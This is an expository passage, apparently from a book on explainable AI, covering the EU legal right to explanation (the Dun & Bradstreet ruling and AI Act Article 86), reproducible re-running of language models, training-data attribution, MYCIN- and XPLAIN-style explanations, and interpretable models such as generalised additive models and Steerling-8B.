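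CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from telling her anything more. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

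She had won, but she still didn't get her explanation. When she asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce the decision, they refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although it had sent her nothing new since losing the case. She took the matter to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list consisted of:

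- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court thought the right to information would be useless if a company could satisfy it with false information. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" has to contain.

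The Court of Justice first compared translations. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, while the German and English words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it is of some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also reasoned that people need the information to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. On 27 February 2025 the court therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case.

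This ruling settled the main point of the academic dispute in favour of a right to explanation. The judges cited Recital 71 in support, but they based the right on a binding article. Under the limits of Article 22, the right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have significant effects. The same court had already interpreted those limits broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone.

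The court also said that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Merely communicating "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describing every step of the decision in detail, doesn't satisfy the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges added that a complicated process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

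They added that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended with Chris Russell in 2017, while maintaining that the GDPR did not require it.

The judgment separates re-tracing from explaining in practice. Most of what the expert asked for would have let CK re-trace her score. With the formula and her values, she could have repeated the calculation and checked the company's result. The court did not think that this alone would help her understand the result, just as the loan applicant could not tell from the calculation that her debts had decided the refusal.

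The German version of the court's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to *nachvollziehen* the decision and contest it. The English version, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses "understand" there. German was the language of the case. Since the court rejected a bare list of steps, *nachvollziehen* must mean understanding here rather than re-tracing.

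The court did not specify which variation a company should report. If a woman's sex affected her score, learning that a man with the same data would have got the contract would not help her get a phone, but it would give her very good grounds for contesting the decision. A company that can choose the variation has an obvious motive to report a variation in her address instead.

CK would also have difficulty knowing whether the explanation was true. The court required an account of what the company "actually applied", and said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the good score it had sent her and the actual assessment. But it did not adopt the expert's list, which would have given her a way to check. An explanation of a few sentences is easier to understand than a formula, but also easier to fake. Someone must therefore still re-trace the decision, though that may be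 an official rather than the customer. Data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

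CK's case also suggests that secrecy, and not only model complexity, creates demand for explanations. The score was a black box to her because the company wouldn't show her how it worked. The judgment doesn't describe the formula, but a score that gives some facts about a person equal weight doesn't have to involve a neural network.

The field did not begin because of the law. DARPA formulated its programme in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR, and the American rule on refused credit had existed for almost forty years without leading to anything similar. But European law made explanation a duty that courts could enforce, even against companies with no scientific interest in their own models.

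### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to explanation, which is named in the title of Article 86. The current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

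"High-risk" here means the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, school admissions, asylum applications and credit scoring. Article 86 doesn't cover critical infrastructure, which is also on that list, and credit scoring doesn't include systems for detecting financial fraud.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it therefore adds most where a person makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover those cases. If a loan officer refuses an application after considering it along with the model's score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. But the bank has to explain only the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and it could perhaps do that without knowing why the model gave that score.

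It is hard to establish when this right begins. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone part of it. The European Parliament adopted *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) on 16 June, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* say that the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III have moved to December 2027. Readers might naturally assume that Article 86 has moved with them.

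According to the official text, Article 86 of the AI Act has not been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which it moves to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, under "Remedies", and no amendment gives it a separate date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

It is less certain whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. One reading is that Article 86 only needs to refer to Annex III, which is already in the Act. Another is that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the right covers nothing for now. The legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 too but didn't, which favours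 the first reading. But Article 6 also exempts some systems on the list, and it would be odd to apply the list for sixteen months without its exemptions. Until a court decides, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if a machine made the decision alone.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank therefore seems able to avoid Article 86 indefinitely by leaving an old scoring model unchanged, which gives it an awkward incentive to keep using that model.

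### Developers, banks and overseers

In CK's case, the person affected by the decision wanted an explanation. Language models have led other people to want one too. A scoring model does one job for one company, but a company can build a customer-service chatbot, a loan assistant and a programming tool on the same language model, usually without having trained it. An *agent*, a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, can also make many decisions in a row unsupervised. When one of those decisions goes wrong, the company that runs the agent often has to ask why before any customer does.

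The 2026 amendments reflect some of this demand. If a bank starts assessing borrowers with a general-purpose AI system that another company built, Article 25 of the Act makes the bank legally responsible for it as a high-risk system. The amended article requires the original company to give the bank adequate technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failures, and the technical access it needs for testing. The original company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The duties are in the postponed part of the Act, so they begin in December 2027 for credit scoring.

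If a customer invokes Article 86, the bank has to explain a decision that it based on a system it didn't build, so it needs an explanation itself. Documentation of known failures would help it understand the system, and testing would show what change to an application would have changed the result. Neither guarantees an answer about a particular customer.

The new Article 75a also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" the AI systems it supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The article lists explanations separately from access, which makes sense because access alone wouldn't tell officials what a language model was doing, just as a formula alone wasn't enough for CK. The legislators also considered agents, since a new annex for the bodies that certify AI systems has a category that includes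 "Agentic AI".

These provisions are evidence that lawmakers want explanations from the companies that build AI systems, not that the companies have them. Some AI laboratories want to understand their own models for safety reasons, which suggests that they don't yet understand them. The AI Office can fine a company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could lead to a fine. A company that can't tell whether its explanation is faithful can't know whether it has complied.

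## Re-tracing a decision by recording and repeating it

A bank may have to show a court what its model did months after refusing an application. An official checking the bank's explanation could use a log of what went into the decision, a re-run of the model that gives the same output, or a record of every intermediate step. For the applicant, a list of steps would not be enough, as CK's case showed.

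### What to store

A log identifies everything that produced the decision. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) call a prediction traceable if someone can recover the exact model and training run behind it, and how the developers split and prepared the data. For a refused loan, the bank would store the application as the model received it, the output, the time, the model's version, and settings such as the pass mark. Engineers usually identify the model and data files by a *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

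Muhammad and colleagues also built a proof of concept for a program that can block the release of a model with inadequate records. It scores traceability and explainability separately and uses the lower score, so a company can't make up for poor explanations by keeping good logs.

To repeat the decision, the bank has to keep the files as well as their hashes. It needs the parameters, the program that ran them, the exact input and, if chance played a part, the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. It may also need the same kind of chip and the same software versions, because these can affect how the computer rounds numbers.

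A record of every intermediate step in the loan formula would fit on one line. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A person checking one multiplication per second would need about 250 years for a single token. If a re-run is exact, an investigator can repeat the decision and record whichever steps turn out to matter, so nobody has to store them all in advance.

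An agent's decisions are harder to re-trace because they depend partly on outside systems. Suppose a bank's agent checks an applicant's employer on a public website, queries a credit agency and then recommends a refusal. By the time anyone investigates, the website may have changed and the agency may have updated its file. Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, expected many AI systems to work in environments that change "often in non-reproducible ways". The bank therefore has to store, in order, every request the agent sends to an outside tool and every reply. In a re-run, the bank would give the agent the stored replies instead of calling the tools again. This also prevents the agent from repeating an action with real effects, such as sending the applicant a second letter. If the credit agency used its own model, the bank's record would include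 the agency's reply but not how the model produced it.

### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

The loan formula gives the same score every time, but chatbots often give different answers to the same question. This variation is usually deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The program running the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0, the program always picks the token with the highest score.

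Answers can vary even at temperature 0 because computers round numbers. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Language models usually work with fewer digits than this, so their rounding errors are larger. When two tokens have almost equal scores, adding the same numbers in a different order can change which one scores higher.

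But a computer that always added in the same order would always round the same way, so something must be changing the order. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation to other users' requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the programs on its chips divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, thinking that the order depended on which part of the chip finished first, but the paper pointed out that a chip can multiply the same two tables of numbers a thousand times and get exactly the same result each time.

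In one test, the language model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but the rest of each answer builds on the words before it, so a small difference can lead to others.

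The engineers then rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that each added them in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

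In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown. When one of 11 simultaneous requests had to be repeatable, all of them slowed down, and the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates text the fast way, recomputes it in short stretches with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Only requests that must be repeatable go through this check. They argue that audits and software tests need exact repetition, while creative writing benefits from variation.

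A stricter test is to compare the model's scores for every possible next token, since the scores can differ even when the text is the same. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this while varying the batch size, how the server split up long prompts, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With the small model Gemma3-4B, the repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, had some mismatches in every kind of test. Their program, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mismatch that changes no words may not matter to a bank, but it should matter to an investigator who wants the original intermediate steps.

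Random sampling does not have to prevent repetition either. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* gives an example with temperature 0.7 and a fixed seed that should produce the same answer each time. But the operator has to turn on the repeatable mode before the decision. If the model ran on an ordinary server and nobody stored the batch sizes, it may be impossible to recreate the conditions that led to "New York City".

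### From an output back to the training data

A re-run shows how fixed parameters turned an input into an output, but not how training produced those parameters. Finding that out requires looking at the training data. Ideally, one would remove one example, retrain the model and see whether its output changed, but repeating this for billions of examples would take far too long.

*Influence functions*, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. The formula for the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is:

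influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts something. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example changes as each parameter changes, and so how strongly that example affected the parameters during training. The matrix H describes how steeply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives how far the parameters would move without the example. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the loss on the output. If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the actual size of the change.

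Suppose a model has only one parameter, its prediction of a number, and training has set this to 5, the average of 2, 4 and 9. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The method estimates that removing the 9 would change the prediction by −4/3, to about 3.7, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is poor because the method assumes a tiny change to the data, and the 9 is a third of the data. With thousands of examples, the estimate would be very close.

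The problems are worse for neural networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, which it rarely does. For a language model, H is also so large that researchers have to approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method still finds the right examples. They removed all the sentences with a particular property from a collection of text, such as those stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland or those using a certain grammatical construction. They trained one small language model with these sentences and another without them, to confirm that the first had learned the property from them. Then they checked whether influence functions picked out these sentences. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

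The paper also reports that in earlier results for larger models, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. That is not necessarily a failure, because a model may learn a fact partly from documents that don't state it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes a more serious problem in recent studies of language models, where influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually remove examples or change their weight.

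*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and searches for matching text. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. The system finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, and shows the documents they appear in. For the largest OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The researchers sorted the data in advance, so the program can look up a phrase the way one looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, a search took 4.46 seconds on average. A language model gave the first document shown an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

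In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and the system found one step of the solution, the calculation of a binomial coefficient as 210, word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting such matches as causes. The model might have learned the method from thousands of other documents and written the same line without this one.

The system can also miss a real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the system struggled to trace longer passages of code after someone had renamed the variables. It can overstate a match too, because it merges overlapping matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

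The most discouraging result for explaining decisions comes from *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision may be only one word long, which leaves little to match. The same is true of a refused loan. The word "refused" appears in countless documents, and finding them would not help the applicant.

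### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, produced a much better trace because its steps were rules that doctors could read. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve the goal and then to the facts those rules needed. If it couldn't infer a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. It kept a *history tree* of each consultation, which recorded every goal, the rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed. Because the rules were built from only about 60 basic components, a program could translate them into English.

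*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. MYCIN has already established three facts about the organism. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves one level up the tree to show that it needs the family to identify the organism using Rule 003.

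The HOW command went down the tree instead. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When the doctor asked how it had obtained the result of the Gram stain, a laboratory test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers were faithful because they came from the rules the program was using. But WHY had only one meaning, roughly "Why do you want this information?" MYCIN answered it by finding the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served.

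### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey discovered how much this left out when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of his 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it: the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he had known what every word in the rule meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

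Clancey called this missing reason the rule's *justification*. MYCIN also lacked *structure*, the general categories that relate one rule to another. For example, it didn't represent the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It also lacked an explicit *strategy*, a plan for what to consider first. Rule writers often put a rule's conditions in a sensible order, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial, but they didn't record their reasons for the order.

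The order of the rules could be even less meaningful. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. Rules got their numbers in the order people entered them. The numbers accurately explain why MYCIN asked one question first, but that explanation would teach a medical student nothing about diagnosis.

Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand, so he didn't think simply adding more steps was the remedy. The reason for the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, with no natural place to stop, but few people need to be told why black teeth are undesirable. He wrote a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules by relating each to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the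 body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

A familiar idea can also be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited this explanation, but Clancey noted that it still helped students remember the rule.

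### Swartout's XPLAIN

William Swartout found the same problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he gives the example of a user asking why the program asked for the patient's calcium level. The answer was that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that the program was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The program's traces also included bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list, that was more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

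The program never mentioned that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. The programmers knew this, but the program could calculate the right dose without that fact. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

His solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advice program and recorded why it wrote each step. He gave XPLAIN a *domain model* of medical facts about causes and effects, and a set of *domain principles*, which were general methods. One principle was to look for any finding that causes the same dangerous effect as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding. XPLAIN searched the domain model for such findings and found high calcium and low potassium. It then wrote the steps that checked for each, and stored the principle and the facts that had led to them.

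When a user asked why the new program needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, that digitalis can do the same, and that it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN could justify the advice only because people had written down the medical facts and principles. If a fact in the domain model had been wrong, the program would have given a bad recommendation and a faithful account of the faulty reasoning behind it. XPLAIN reproduced only major parts of the old digitalis program, so writing down the knowledge for a whole field of medicine would have been a far larger job.

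### What a complete record leaves out

Engineers can record every operation of a neural network, just as MYCIN recorded every rule it tried. Doctors could understand each entry in MYCIN's record, though Clancey still had to ask why the rules were correct. People reading a neural network's record have to start by working out what the entries mean. Some researchers use such recordings to draw attribution graphs, which show which internal features influenced which others, but they have to find meaningful features first.

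Following XPLAIN's example, engineers could instead record how the network was made by logging every step of training. But each step would show only that certain parameters changed slightly to reduce the loss on a few examples. XPLAIN's record contained medical reasons because Swartout had supplied them. No one supplies a reason for each parameter of a neural network, so a training log doesn't contain such reasons.

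### When an explanation needs an exact re-trace

Many explanations don't need a re-trace. The pathologist gave his explanation without one. The adviser who re-ran the loan application with "low debt" ticked needed only a model that behaved like the original, so a tiny rounding difference would rarely have mattered.

Repeating a decision is still useful for finding its causes. Stoica and colleagues considered the ability to "record and faithfully replay" a computation one part of making decisions explainable, because an investigator can then change the input and see whether the decision changes. For example, if a security camera raised a false alarm, the investigator could hide parts of the picture until the alarm no longer went off.

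This works less well if the model's output varies by itself. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant but approves her when the adviser enters lower debts. If it also sometimes approves the original application, the lower debts may have made no difference. Running both versions with the same random choices would remove this doubt, but only for those choices. It may be better to run them many times. If, for example, the model refused the original application 97 times out of 100 and the one with lower debts 4 times, the applicant would have good reason to reduce her debts.

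Some questions can be answered only by reproducing the exact conditions of a run. In the Feynman experiment, the prompt, the parameters and the temperature were the same in all 1,000 runs, so none of them explains why 8 answers continued with "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York". The answers differed because the server had grouped the requests differently, which changed how it rounded numbers. If a loan refusal depended on such a difference, repeated runs would show that the decision was unstable, but only an exact re-trace would show that the server's load had caused the refusal.

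## Understanding how a model works

People can show that they understand a model by following its calculation and explaining what the steps are for, by predicting what it would do in a changed case, or by altering it and getting the change they wanted. For example, the second loan model gives a bonus to applicants who have both a good income and low debt. If the bank lowers the pass mark from 20 to 10, someone who understands the model can see, without redoing the table, that late payments will now decide some cases, because applicants with only one of the two advantages score exactly 10 and have no points to spare.

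Henk de Regt similarly argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that scientists understand phenomena by basing their explanations on intelligible theories, and that a theory is intelligible if they have the skills to use it fruitfully. A review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his test, which is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell without calculating that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure.

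Whether someone passes this test depends on the person as well as the theory. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories count as intelligible varies with context and can change over time. The same is presumably true of models, so calling a model interpretable means little without saying for whom. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) also propose defining understanding by what people can do, in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. This is a stricter standard than users' own ratings on the System Causability Scale.

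### Simplifications that still give understanding

"It approves people with a good income and low debt" leaves out the points, the bonus and the pass mark. Scientists use many descriptions like this, and some are false as well as incomplete. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors,

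(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a and b depend on the gas. It is more accurate, but a student who learns only the simpler law still understands gases better than before.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends after-the-fact explanations. Critics call them rationalisations because they come from a second, simpler model that works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that such a model can still give significant understanding, because even a false model can supply information about the relevant causal patterns. On his account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation containing this information and can use it.

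He also suggests that a useful simplification, unlike a mistake, should make the model easier to understand, openly set negligible factors to zero, and bring out the pattern the user cares about. He adds that these signs count only if the model also predicts well.

The comparison with gases is good but imperfect. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, but the user of a simplified account of a neural network often doesn't know when that account fails.

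### Understanding the model and understanding the world

People often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that they can do this without understanding much about the model itself. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although each coin needs only a few similar neighbours.

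Anyone can understand this simulation completely. But it showed only how segregation could arise. It didn't explain segregation in any real city until researchers found evidence that people do move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a lack of this kind of evidence *link uncertainty*, and thinks it limits our understanding of the world more than a model's opacity does.

She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

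- One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already have good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand which moles need treatment.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test revealed little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the causes of disease.
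- A third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with that theory.

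Sullivan is right that looking inside the third network would not provide the missing evidence about hormones. The melanoma case is less convincing, because if the network found a new visual sign of cancer, doctors would have to identify the sign before they could learn anything from it, which would require looking into the network or testing it. Sullivan herself wants developers to check which parts of an image matter, so they can reject a network that relies on the wrong ones. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models like Schelling's and considers learned models as *phenomenological* models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it.

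People can also understand a model and still be wrong about the world. The best-known example in explainable AI involves a model that people could read.

### Models simple enough to read

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that produced readable rules from the same data learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

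The pattern was real, and Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in their parameters. The researchers could perhaps have removed this pattern once they knew about it, but Caruana worried about other bad patterns that the rule-learning program had missed. The researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum, even though it was less accurate.

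Caruana and his colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a *generalised additive model*. It has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or blood pressure, and each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data. In the first loan model, every f was a straight line. Here the curve for age can stay flat until 50, climb steeply and then level off. A person can print each curve as a graph, look up a patient's value on each one and add the results.

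Such a model is easy to understand because the terms don't affect one another. If the age curve rises by 0.3 between 60 and 70, ten more years add 0.3 to every 60-year-old's score, whatever other health problems they have. The researchers also allowed some terms that depend on two facts, like the bonus in the second loan model. A person can still read these as coloured grids. Terms that depend on many facts would be more flexible, but no one could draw them.

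The new model learned that asthma lowers the risk, as the rules had. According to Caruana (2022), it also predicted lower risks for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Its age curve had a strange shape above 100. He warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy. Someone who finds such a problem can redraw the curve. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana reports that models of this kind are often as accurate as more complex ones.

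This is understanding in the full sense, because people can follow the model, predict its output and change it. But the graph showed only that asthma lowered the score. Explaining why required knowledge of hospitals, and without it, someone might have concluded that asthma protects people. Caruana considers the original model good enough for a health insurer, which only needs to predict who will die under the usual care, but a hospital has to repair the model before using it to choose care.

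### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes her 2019 claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The reasoning is that a simple explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about those cases.

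Sullivan replies, much like Fleisher, that science has never required strict truth. This weakens the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but it doesn't resolve Rudin's practical point that nobody should settle for an approximate explanation of a black box if an equally accurate readable model is available.

Rudin has therefore put much of her effort into showing that such a model often exists. In an August 2026 interview, Scallan's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalls using machine learning to help maintain New York's power grid, using records that went back to the 1880s. Her black-box model suggested repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected models were more accurate than the black boxes.

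Her general argument is based on a fact about data that the statistician Leo Breiman named the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the set of these good models:

all f for which loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε,

where ε is a difference in loss too small for anybody to care about. If this set is large, it is likely to include some simple models. Rudin says that she and her collaborators have proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

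Noise in the data makes it harder to tell simple and complex models apart by their accuracy. Suppose that out of every 100 loan applicants with the same recorded facts, 80 repay and 20 don't, for reasons that aren't in the records. No model can do better than predict that all 100 will repay. A complex model can match the old records more closely by memorising chance patterns in them, but these won't recur among new applicants.

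Rudin also points out that a variable can be important in one model in the Rashomon set and unimportant in another. The second loan model subtracts 15 points for a late payment. A model that checks only for good income and low debt ignores late payments but makes the same eight decisions. Other equally accurate models might give particular people different decisions, so a bank could truthfully tell an applicant "The model refused you because of your debts" when another of these models would have approved the application. The applicant could reasonably ask why the bank chose its model.

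Rudin's claim is strongest for the cases she names, including loans, criminal risk and many problems in health care, where each input is a meaningful fact and the outcome is noisy. Fleisher notes that many developers think neural networks have a large advantage in recognising images, playing games and translating. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a model that adds up a separate curve for each one would be inaccurate and hard to read. Making a model readable in these areas requires first finding more meaningful units.

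### Language models built to be interpretable

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build such units into a language model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. To choose the units, they first used a program to extract hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. Another program then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

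Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary kind of neural network. Just before the output, the researchers inserted a layer that represents the concepts, so that the score of each possible next token is a sum:

score = contributions of known concepts + contribution of everything else.

The second part is needed because no list of concepts covers everything in a text. The researchers trained the model to match the concept labels as well as to predict text. Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept contributed to an output, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

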